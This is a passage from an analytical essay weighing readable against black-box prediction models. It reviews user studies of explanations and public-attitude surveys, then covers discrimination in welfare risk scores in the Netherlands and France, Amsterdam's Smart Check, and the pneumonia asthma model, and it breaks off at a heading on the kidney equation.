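In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared different types of models and recruited 168 people who worked in school education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group used models that predicted which students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The real estate group used models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

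Each participant used one black-box model (a random forest) and one readable model (either a linear formula or a decision tree drawn as a diagram). Some forests came with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and then named its most important input.

Readable models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either task, and participants found the readable models more confusing. People with the tree did worst at naming the most important input. Many picked the input at the top of the diagram, even though they had already seen information about how much each input mattered. Sokol and Vogt warned about this habit.

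That information weakens the comparison because all participants received it, whichever model they used, so nobody was tested on a black box without it. The samples were also too small to establish that the models were equally easy to understand. Each task produced about 160 answers for each kind of model in each field, so a true difference of five percentage points would usually go undetected. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people understand a tree better simply because they can see all of it.

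Bell and colleagues also found that the best black box and the best readable model were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the houses each model ranked highest, 85% of the best black box's positive predictions were correct, against 78% for the best readable model. The researchers did not try an additive model, which might have narrowed the gap.

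Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Six used an additive model with its plots, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted ensemble that was about equally accurate. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so predicted income spiked at that age.

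On average, the data scientists noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Four of the 11 questioned the age data. One user of the additive model accepted the spike with the words "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half of the participants, they rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. Users of the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort than users of SHAP, a popular method for explaining black-box models. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. These results are evidence for using a readable model rather than a black box with an explanation added.

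Despite this understanding, the two groups did not differ in how ready they thought the model was for deployment, and about two thirds of all participants rated it favourably. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores in the charts of individual predictions represented.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues later tested 119 machine-learning practitioners on similar income data in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They asked each person five multiple-choice questions, such as which change would raise someone's predicted income above $50,000. The control group had a boosted ensemble and no ready-made charts of the model's behaviour, but could write code to produce some. The other groups had static charts or an interactive tool. The times and scores in the table are averages.

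| Group | People | Minutes | Correct answers | Hints opened (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 3.1 |
| EBM with its charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 1.4 |
| Boosted ensemble with SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 1.5 |
| Interactive tool for the EBM | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 3.2 |
| Interactive tool for the boosted ensemble | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40% on average. The groups with charts or tools did hardly better than that, but they weren't guessing at random. Most of their wrong answers were ones that the charts, or common beliefs about income, made tempting. The researchers conclude that ready-made charts encourage people to settle for an answer that looks good enough.

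The result does not mean that people do better with no explanation, because the control group could open hints, and for at least one question the hint contained a chart that the other groups saw from the start. Hints alone cannot account for the result, because the groups with interactive tools opened just as many and still did badly. A more likely reason is that the control group had to investigate the model themselves. People in the third flat-pricing experiment were also better at catching mistakes after studying the cases on their own.

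The EBM and SHAP groups had almost the same score. Each group had about 25 people, so the comparison could have revealed only a large advantage for the readable model. But the result suggests that the better chart-reading in the 2020 survey may not help much with questions that require reasoning about the model.

### Explaining a biased model

Rudin argues that people must be able to read a model to detect bias in it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea by adding explanations to a biased black box. Each of the 818 participants, most of them not experts, looked at a loan model's decisions on seven applicants. The model was a boosted ensemble with five inputs, including sex, and most versions favoured men. In the underlying data, 31% of men but only 11% of women had the outcome that counted as deserving a loan.

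The researchers compared six kinds of chart from existing explanation tools. People scored an average of 39 on comprehension with charts that showed the effect of each input directly, and 23 with charts from which they had to infer it. People who understood the model better tended to see more bias in it and to trust it less, which is a good result because the model was untrustworthy.

Follow-up experiments changed one thing at a time. Making a chart more explicit improved people's detection of bias by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. A fairer model raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. But redesigning the chart so that people perceived less bias also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the model's bias had not changed. An institution that judged its explanations by how much people trusted the model could therefore choose the chart that best hid the bias.

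The bias was easy for these participants to find because the chart listed sex as an input and showed its effect. Lenders commonly leave sex out, but a model can still treat women worse through a proxy such as occupation or working hours. Someone reading a chart, or even the full formula, may then see nothing suspicious.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani found that extra information can make people more willing to accept discrimination. They built a model that predicts that Black men who graduate from law school will fail the bar exam and that all other law graduates will pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

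The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the model's origins. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's other characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but the additions gave no insight into how the model worked or whether it was fair.

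The people who saw the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also accepted 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. On a seven-point scale of racial fairness, the group with the least information rated the model 3.9, and both other groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ clearly between the groups. Nobody worked out the rule, and only three people came close to understanding part of it.

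Anyone could have read the model, which was a black box only because the researchers kept its rule secret. No group saw the rule, so the experiment tested the effect of added material, not of the model's form. If anything, the experiment supports Rudin's case, because a sentence stating the rule would probably have exposed the discrimination to almost everyone. It also shows that an institution can disclose a lot of accurate information about a model and leave people more trusting without helping them understand it.

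### Where understanding a model helped

Readable models have done better when people learned from them or searched them for faults. In a pilot for the third flat-pricing experiment, participants who saw the two-input formula began to price new flats as the model did before seeing its predictions. They had apparently memorised how much each bathroom and square foot added to the price. Learning a rule this way could help a field worker who has to decide without a computer, but the worker would also learn the rule's mistakes.

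The readable formula helped the researchers design flats that it would price badly, because they could see that it put a high value on bathrooms whatever the size of the flat. They point out that finding such cases would have been harder with a real black box. They knew what they were looking for, whereas their participants had to notice a problem while doing something else. One of the 11 data scientists similarly said that it is hard to evaluate what a tool shows without a hypothesis to test. A bank may therefore gain more from a readable model when an analyst searches for its errors before launch than when loan officers glance at it hundreds of times a week.

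*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites two studies that found further benefits of understanding a model. In one, people and a model performed better as a team when the people had a more accurate idea of how the model would behave. In the other, this kind of understanding helped users correct a model's faults. These are good reasons to want users to understand a model, but they are not direct evidence for simple models, because people can also learn how a black box behaves from practice or from its past mistakes.

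### What these experiments leave out

An advocate of simple models could reply that most of these participants had little reason to think hard. The people pricing flats received a fixed fee of between $1 and $2.50, however accurate their estimates were. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the teachers in their study had no connection with a real student whose tutoring depended on the answer. Novelty may matter too, since a loan officer who has used the same scorecard for three years can probably spot an odd case more quickly than someone who first saw a formula ten minutes ago and is still working out what the numbers mean.

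Two details of the flat-pricing experiments may have put the simple formula at a disadvantage. People could see eight facts about each flat while the formula used only two, so they may have thought the formula too crude to follow. The experiments also tested only linear formulas, and a rule list might have made it easier to notice that the model had no rule about unusual layouts.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience made people slightly less likely to accept answers that only looked right on a chart, but no less likely to settle for a good-enough answer. The participants in both studies were people who build models. A judge or doctor who knows the cases well but not the mathematics might react differently,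 but the experiments described here did not include judges or doctors.

A better trial would measure people's decisions as well as their understanding. It would randomly assign working caseworkers to a readable model or a black box, each with the accuracy it would have in practice. Researchers have run a randomised trial of a simple pretrial score, so field trials of this kind are possible. The trial would count both the model's mistakes that caseworkers correct and the correct predictions they overrule, since even someone who overrules a model at random will correct some of its errors. It would also last long enough for caseworkers to get used to the model.

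Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 2% of loan files contain a serious error, and that officers using a black box notice half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%, researchers would need about 385 files with errors in each group, or about 19,000 files per group in total. They could use far fewer files if they planted errors in them, but officers who see too many errors may become unusually alert.

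These experiments also put people in the role of the model's user or builder. None of them involved a refused applicant using a readable formula to get a decision reversed. Such reversals might make up for the additional wrongful refusals caused by a slightly less accurate points score. A trial could measure this by recording how many people challenge a decision, how many succeed, and how many wrongful refusals remain.

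### What people say they want

Surveys avoid some of these difficulties by asking people what they value. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for each of twenty AI systems to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures.

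Samples chosen to represent the US and UK populations gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. People also cared more about explanations when a system allocated something scarce. A separate experiment varied the stakes and the scarcity in uses such as allocating vaccines and hiring, and confirmed that higher stakes and greater scarcity each raised the ratings.

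The researchers then asked people to use a slider to choose between explainability and accuracy. People favoured accuracy, including when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations.

This result may not show public support for black boxes, because Nussberger and colleagues had told participants that, in practice, a more accurate AI is often less explainable. Rudin denies this for most tabular data, and some of the benchmark results support her. Someone who would give up explanations to prevent many wrong decisions might not give them up to prevent only a few. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, also start from the premise that the most accurate approaches are often the least transparent.

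Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked two citizens' juries in the UK to weigh accuracy against explainability. Citizens' juries are groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and discuss it before giving their views. The jurors valued explainability less in health care than in other settings, where they valued it as much as accuracy or more. The researchers concluded that citizens may value explainability in health care less than professionals often assume.

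Two juries are too few to show what the whole country thinks, but the jurors' reasons are informative. Their arguments for accuracy were that decisions affect individuals and society, and that services would be more efficient. They said explainability gives people a chance to learn and improve their prospects, and helps humans find and correct bias. The chance to learn may explain why context mattered. A rejected job applicant can use a reason to prepare for the next application, whereas a patient in an emergency mostly needs the right diagnosis.

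Bell and colleagues cite research in which physicians preferred systems that came with explanations, but these were post hoc explanations that work with any model. A hospital could satisfy that preference while keeping its black box, so the preference does not favor simple models, however much moral weight clinicians' preferences deserve.

A stated preference also doesn't show that people would benefit from getting what they ask for. In the first flat-pricing experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, but followed both equally closely. Bell and colleagues describe earlier research at an employment service, where staff preferred a system whose explanations made no sense to them over one with no explanations. The same is true of a preference for accuracy, because a more accurate model helps only if its users follow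 it when it is right. In the bar-exam experiment, the people who saw the most irrelevant material were the most satisfied with the explanation and the most likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

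## Simple risk scores in European welfare systems

Welfare agencies use scores from interpretable models to help decide whom to investigate, so the people scored have something to lose. The Dutch student finance agency and the French family benefits fund both used simple scores for years, and critics accused both of discrimination. Amsterdam piloted an explainable boosting machine in 2023 and abandoned it after finding bias. These cases bear more on the ethical claim for simple models than on the accuracy claim.

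Three measures of fairness matter here. The selection rate is the share of a group that a score flags for investigation. The false positive rate is the share it flags among group members whose files are in order. Precision is the share of flagged people who turn out to have a problem. Two groups can have the same precision but very different false positive rates, which is one of the main issues in the French dispute.

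### Student grants in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a risk score to choose whose address to check. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, the score's developers relied on their own "experiences" and "common sense". They did not use a computer to fit the score to past cases.

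The score had three inputs: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Students in vocational education scored higher than university students, and those at the two lowest vocational levels scored higher still. Younger students and those who lived near their parents also got higher scores. Caseworkers then picked whom to investigate using further criteria, such as whether a student lived alone or how much floor space each resident had.

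The model was meant to predict misuse of the larger grant, but DUO never evaluated how well the three inputs did this. Nobody could say how much accuracy the agency would have gained or lost by using another model.

All three inputs turned out to be proxies for migration background, which was not itself an input. An external study for the education minister found that students with a non-European migration background were disproportionately likely to be rated high risk and less likely than others to be rated low risk. Caseworkers also sent investigators to these students' homes disproportionately often, probably in part because the manual criteria were proxies too.

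Modest differences between groups on single inputs can combine into a large difference in selection rates. In an invented example, a student counts as high risk if they are in vocational education and live near their parents. In one group, 50% of students meet each condition, and in another, 30% do. If the two conditions are unrelated within each group, 25% of the first group and 9% of the second count as high risk, so the first group's selection rate is nearly three times as high.

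A high score could lead to an unannounced home visit by investigators, who also questioned neighbours. A change in the law had lowered the standard of proof DUO had to meet. A student who failed the check had to repay the extra grant and could also be fined.

DUO employees and students' lawyers raised concerns about bias over many years, but the agency did not investigate them properly. The minister did not suspend the system until June 2023, after journalists had reported the allegations. The external study confirmed the bias in March 2024, and the government apologised for indirect discrimination. In October 2024 a district court annulled DUO's decision to withdraw one student's grant, because a discriminatory profile had led to the investigation. The following month the minister announced that the government would reverse every decision based on the system and compensate the students.

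Amnesty International, which campaigned on the case, thinks the government admitted too little. It argues that scoring vocational students higher also discriminated by social and economic position, since these students tend to end up with lower incomes and worse health than university graduates. Anyone who reads the score can see that it penalises vocational education, so Amnesty can make this complaint without statistics about proxies.

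The racial disparity was harder to see. A reader who knows the Netherlands might have suspected it from the model's three inputs, but confirming it took data on students' backgrounds. Students and their lawyers had the most reason to examine the score, but DUO told them too little about it for them to challenge it. The model stayed in use for eleven years, even though it was about as readable as a model can be.

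### Family benefits in France

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees France's family benefits, and its local offices pay 13.8 million households every month. Many payments depend on what claimants report about their income and household, so some people receive too much and others too little. CNAF uses a risk score to find households it may have overpaid.

The score has long had a simple form. *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a written question by National Assembly member Couturier, described a version that added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total to a score from 0 to 1. But CNAF kept the version in use secret, which made it a black box to claimants. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association that leads a court case against the score, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026)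 that CNAF released the code of a new version on 15 January 2026.

CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the fund chose logistic regression because people can understand the model and it takes little computing power. The new version has two models. The first uses 17 variables and covers months when claimants filled in their own income declarations. The second uses 11 and covers months after a reform, since which the declarations are filled in automatically with data from employers and benefit agencies. A household's score is a time-weighted average of the two models' scores, and the first model will drop out in March 2027.

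The target is an overpayment of at least €600 that has lasted at least six months. CNAF left out underpayments because they are less common and most get corrected anyway. After two years, 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected, compared with 60% of overpayments. Even so, underpayments made up a quarter of the total amount that CNAF's checks of all kinds corrected in 2024.

CNAF fitted both models to 12,000 files that it had picked at random and checked. Random selection is a strength because a model trained on people an agency already suspected may reproduce those suspicions. It also lets an agency estimate how common overpayments are in every kind of household. In CNAF's sample, 18% of households had an overpayment of the target size.

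#### Reading the coefficients

CNAF published an odds ratio for every category of every variable. An odds ratio is the factor by which the category multiplies the odds of a target overpayment, other things being equal. The table applies these factors to two invented households. One is a lone mother earning just under the minimum wage, who gets €700 a month in benefits, including €200 from the *prime d'activité*, an in-work benefit. The other is a couple who both work, earn over twice the minimum wage and get a small family allowance. For both households, all other factors are 1.

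| Variable | Lone mother, first model | Lone mother, second model | Couple, first model | Couple, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work of claimant and partner | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total benefits | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| In-work benefit | 1.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maintenance payments | 1.9 | not used | 1 | not used |
| Product | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

In the first model, the mother's odds are about 15 times the couple's. If the couple's risk were 2%, hers would be about 23%. The model has no variable for sex or lone parenthood. Her score is high because she has a low income and receives benefits whose rules are easy to get wrong.

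The mother can check this calculation, which she could not have done before 2026. But several of the published factors are easy to misread. For maintenance payments, the factor is 1.9 both for people who declare maintenance and for people who declare that they receive none. Only households that have made no such declaration, 45% of the sample, get a factor of 1. The variable probably measures little more than whether a household has to file quarterly income declarations, although it sounds as if it singles out separated parents.

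A factor can also point the opposite way from the raw figures. Welfare recipients with a plan to help them back into work get a factor of 0.9, which lowers their score. Yet 30% of them had a target overpayment, compared with 17% of other households. The plan lowers the estimated risk only relative to otherwise similar households, and other variables have already raised the score of people on this benefit.

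A factor of 1 does not mean neutral treatment either. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with members of the fund's ethics committee, considers whether the variable for work discriminates against lone parents. The variable puts 98% of them in a category called "other situations", which, according to the minutes, carries no added risk because its factor is 1. But its factor is 1 only because CNAF chose that category as the baseline. If CNAF had used couples who both work as the baseline, the same model would give these lone parents a factor of 1.25. The better argument for CNAF is that the category also includes single people without children and some couples, so it doesn't single out lone parents.

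One variable in the second model raises the risk scores of people who correct their records. If a household has lowered the pre-filled income on at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and the specialist unit has not verified the changes, the model multiplies its odds of a target overpayment by 2.9. In the sample, 48% of these households had such an overpayment. A claimant who keeps correcting wages that an employer misreported will therefore face a higher risk of investigation. The evidence for this variable is indirect because it comes from files from 2021 to 2023, before claimants had pre-filled forms to correct. People who correct a form may differ from people who declared less than the employer's data would have shown.

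#### CNAF's safeguards

CNAF set up its ethics committee in March 2025. When CNAF built the new models, it kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. It therefore dropped sex and address, but kept the presence of a child over 19, because some benefits end around that age and the child may have begun to earn. It also removed data on earlier checks and on behaviour, such as how often someone logs in to their account, and it removed nationality, although some benefit rules depend on it.

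The models stay fixed for several years, which prevents the results of one round of checks from influencing who is checked in the next. From March 2026, at least two years must pass between score-based checks of the same household. CNAF also promised to monitor which groups its inspectors check, and to compare the score with two simpler methods, choosing households at random and choosing those that receive the most money.

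Those comparisons matter because CNAF justifies the score partly by its shortage of staff. A random check would find a target overpayment about 18% of the time, so the case for the score depends on how much better it does than that, and on whether sorting households by the size of their benefits would do nearly as well. CNAF (2025) told its ethics committee that the new model found target overpayments more often than the 2018 model, and that the average amount was higher. The planned comparisons don't include a black-box model, so they won't measure the accuracy gap between simple and black-box models.

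#### Who gets the highest scores

According to the ethics committee's minutes, about 31% of lone parents had a target overpayment, compared with 18% of all households, and lone parents accounted for 27% of all such overpayments. Lone parents therefore make up about 16% of households (0.27 × 0.18 / 0.31).

| Among | Lone parents' share |
|---|---|
| All households | about 16% |
| Households with a target overpayment | 27% |
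| Top 5% of scores, new version, second model | 40% |
| Top 5% of scores, new version, first model | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, 2018 version | 49% |

Lone parents are about twice as likely as other households to have a target overpayment, but four times as likely to be in the first model's top 5%. This can happen even if every score is an accurate estimate of risk, because a group with a higher average risk usually makes up a larger share of the cases nearer the top of the ranking.

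Whether that is unfair depends on the measure. Suppose that, among households in the top 5%, 60% of lone parents and 60% of others have a target overpayment, so precision is equal. About 8% of lone parents whose files are in order would still be in the top 5% and attract suspicion, five times the 1.6% rate among other households whose files are in order. CNAF could accurately cite the equal precision to defend the model, and a lone parent could accurately cite the unequal false positive rates to challenge it.

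The committee expected the lone parents' share to fall if CNAF made more checks, because inspectors would go further down the list. Lone parents would make up about half of the households checked if CNAF checked 138,000, and 40–43% if it checked 690,000. The mix of households would be more representative, but the number of lone parents under investigation would rise from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.

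#### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to abandon the score. Their case, number 498440, includes claims of direct and indirect discrimination.

The claim of indirect discrimination relies on an internal CNAF study of October 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, the study compared households in the top 5% of risk scores with all claimants, under both the 2018 model and the new one. Lone parents, particularly lone mothers, were over-represented, as were people on low incomes, unemployed people, couples with at least one foreign partner, and households with a claimant or partner from outside the European Union. Removing sex and nationality from the inputs had not eliminated disparities by sex and nationality.

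CNAF replied that the study was not reliable or significant. The organisations answered that the fund had produced the study itself and that it covered every claimant in 2024, so sampling error could not explain the result. This is a good defence of the over-representation finding, but the finding alone does not establish that the difference is unjustified. CNAF argues that the score serves a legitimate aim, and that households with no income would face more checks under a random draw. This argument has little bearing on households with low but irregular earnings, which the score targets most.

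France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority that deals with discrimination, intervened in October 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the authority concluded that CNAF had not shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate.

To support the claim of direct discrimination, the organisations listed the published odds ratios above 1 that depend on family circumstances or poverty. CNAF says it needs this information to calculate benefits. The organisations distinguish between using a child's age to calculate what a family is owed and using it to decide whom to investigate, since only the second use puts the family at a disadvantage. The distinction is persuasive, but their test has the same weakness as the ethics committee's reasoning about lone parents, because whether a factor is above 1 depends on which category CNAF chose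 as the baseline.

The two sides also disagree about how much the score affects who is checked. Inspectors receive a list of households ranked by score, but also consider other information and travelling distance when choosing whom to check. CNAF points out that 37% of households with scores of 0.9 or more had no check within twelve months. The organisations reply that the share of households checked rises with the score, from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% for those above 0.9. According to the ethics committee's minutes, checks on the top 1% are almost exhaustive.

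La Quadrature du Net wants the Conseil d'État to refer the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so that that court's ruling would apply across Europe. The parties expected a hearing in spring 2026. As of early December 2026, the Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a ruling.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had the earlier Dutch scandals in mind when it developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which social assistance applications to investigate. The city picked an EBM because staff could inspect the effect of each input. The model's 15 inputs excluded nationality and sex. The city trained it to predict whether an application deserved an investigation, using labels from the city's past investigations.

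Smart Check flagged an application if its score was above 0.56. In an EBM that converts its total to a probability with the logistic function, this means a total above about 0.24. Applicants just below and just above the threshold may differ by a single small step on one curve, but only those above it face an investigation.

The city judged fairness mainly by comparing how often the model flagged people in different groups when there was nothing to find. The model's first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more and others less when fitting the model.

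An invented example shows how the standard form of reweighting works. Suppose that the city had investigated 1,000 people and found a problem with 240 of the 400 who were not Dutch (60%) and 240 of the 600 who were (40%). The method gives each case the weight

(share of people in the group × share of people with that outcome) / share of people with both.

A non-Dutch case with a problem counts as 0.8 of a case, and one without a problem as 1.3. For Dutch cases the weights are 1.2 and about 0.87. After weighting, the rate of problems is 48% in both groups, so a feature is no longer useful for predicting risk just because it is a proxy for nationality.

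In tests, reweighting greatly reduced the bias. When the city tried Smart Check on real applications in a 2023 pilot, the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city shelved it.

The invented example suggests one way reweighting might overshoot. If the inputs fully reveal an applicant's nationality, the weights multiply a Dutch applicant's odds by about 1.4 and a non-Dutch applicant's by about 0.6. A Dutch applicant with a true risk of 50% then gets a score of 0.58 and is investigated, while a non-Dutch applicant with a true risk of 60% gets 0.48 and is not. If the old difference between the groups came from biased investigations, the correction is right. If some of that difference was real, or if new applicants differ from the people in the old files, the correction can move wrongful flags from one group to the other.

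Chance may have contributed as well. If a pilot included 500 people in each group whose claims had no problems, and the model flagged a fifth of them, the difference between the two false positive rates would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A city could easily see a gap of three or four points by chance alone.

The city found both biases itself by counting errors in each group, which does not require a readable model. Staff could use the readable curves to look for the inputs responsible, but they could not tell from the curves in advance how the corrected model would treat new applicants. Readability also did little for the city's advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who objected to the model's purpose because they did not want applicants treated as suspects at all.

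### Where the unfairness came from

The choice of target can disadvantage poor households before anyone chooses the form of the model. CNAF's target requires an average overpayment of about €100 a month, and the fund acknowledges that a household receiving larger benefits is automatically more likely to reach that amount. A target that also counted underpayments would send some inspectors to households that the state owes money. CNAF considered other targets but could not say how a threshold of €1,000, for example, would change who gets high scores, because finding out would have required building a new model.

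The three cases suggest that biased training labels, a popular explanation for unfair scores, are only part of the cause. DUO had no training labels. Amsterdam's came from past investigations, which depended on whom officials had suspected and how hard they had looked. CNAF avoided most of this problem by using a random sample, but around two fifths of its highest scores still went to lone parents. Better labels can correct an exaggerated difference between groups, but a model trained on them will still reflect any real difference.

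Inspectors can introduce bias even when the sample is good. In a study for CNAF quoted by La Quadrature du Net, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to treat a high score as a presumption of fraud and to investigate accordingly. An inspector who expects to find something may search longer, and so find more, in the files the score flagged. CNAF's decision not to retrain the model on such results is therefore sensible.

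All three agencies had left ethnicity or nationality out of the score, yet the results still differed between groups in each case. Detecting these differences required data on group membership, which an agency may not hold or may be reluctant to collect.

The harm a high score does depends largely on the investigation that follows. Most of CNAF's 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data, which claimants may hardly notice. Only 166,000 came from the score, but these included 46% of all home visits. During a visit, an inspector can go through the claimant's papers and question the neighbours. Only 7% of the checks based on the score ended in a finding of fraud. An agency could keep the same scoring model and still spare people much of this by writing to them first.

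### What openness added

Readability made the French audit faster and more precise. La Quadrature du Net filed its analysis of the new coefficients 15 days after CNAF published them. It also learned from the code that the variable for children who are students applies only to those over 16, which CNAF's explanatory note had not mentioned. The organisations could not have put a number on each input in a court filing if the model had been a boosted ensemble.

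But they could do this only because CNAF had published the model. The 2018 version was also simple, but in January 2026, more than a year after they had gone to court over it, they were still asking for its variables and odds ratios. The evidence of indirect discrimination came from the internal study, which CNAF could also have carried out on a black box.

Rotterdam, by contrast, ranked welfare recipients for investigation until 2021 with a boosted ensemble that had more than 300 inputs, including sex and command of Dutch. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and their partners obtained the model and its training data, then ran invented profiles through it, changing one characteristic at a time. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the score. Outsiders could audit this black box once they had a copy, although they needed programming skills and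 a good deal of time.

These cases do not show that simple scores are more discriminatory than complex ones. Agencies that publish a readable model, or let outsiders study it, make its faults easier to find, so such models are likely to be over-represented among known scandals. Rotterdam also does not show that black boxes are worse, because its model differed from the others in its inputs and training data as well as its form.

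CNAF could isolate the effect of a model's form by fitting both kinds of model to the same files and comparing their errors for each group. It already has 12,000 randomly chosen files with known outcomes, and it checks another 6,000 every year.

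## Simple scores in medicine and the courts

Doctors and judges also use scores. In three well-studied cases they could read the model, with very different results. Researchers who read a model of pneumonia deaths found an error that could have killed patients. Doctors could see that the formula for kidney function included a multiplier for race, but they kept using it for more than twenty years. In Wisconsin, a randomised trial measured the effect of giving judges a nine-factor points score for people awaiting trial.

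### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project compared several kinds of model. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one of its rules, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

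Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients in the records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The model predicted death after whatever treatment a patient had received. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how likely the patient is to die without that treatment. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home because earlier ones had done well in intensive care.

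The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew how to fix it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They dropped the networks anyway because they could not tell what other such patterns the networks might have learned. A network might have rated pregnant women as low-risk if doctors had treated them especially aggressively. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which made the same mistake about asthma but let them correct it by changing a single weight.

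Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had a curve for each input and ten two-input interactions, the same design as an EBM. Using a readable model here sacrificed little or no accuracy. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for a boosted ensemble, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model.

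The model again treated asthma as lowering the risk of death, but its additive form made this error easy to correct without changing the other terms. In an invented example, a patient's asthma contributes −0.4 and the other terms add up to −2.1. The total of −2.5 means a predicted risk of death of 7.6%, so a hospital that admits people above 10% would send the patient home. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the predicted risk rises to 10.9% and the hospital admits the patient. If the doctor instead sets the term to +0.4, the predicted risk is 15.4%.

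The doctor cannot determine from the data whether +0.4 is the right number, because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. The edit will probably also lower the model's score on a benchmark like those described earlier, even though the unedited version is dangerous. The patients held back for testing received the same care as the rest, so a model that rates asthmatics as safe predicts their deaths better than a corrected one.

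Recognising the error required knowing that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia and where hospitals send patients with both conditions. Neither fact was in the model. The same kind of knowledge made Caruana and colleagues suspicious of two more terms, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Both also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients get care earlier. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either problem, although they had readable models too.

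Where medical knowledge is less firm, a reader can think of an explanation for almost any curve. The predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, by changing people's health insurance and activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They accept that the second jump could be an artefact and propose checking it on another sample. They are right to be cautious, because people who were shown a plot in the laboratory studies often accepted oddities that the researchers had planted.

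Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as a boosted ensemble (both had an AUC of about 0.783), but it had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than examining the whole model. A doctor could use such a list to check one patient's prediction. But the list would leave out any term that wrongly lowered the patient's risk, as asthma did.

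### The race term in the kidney equation

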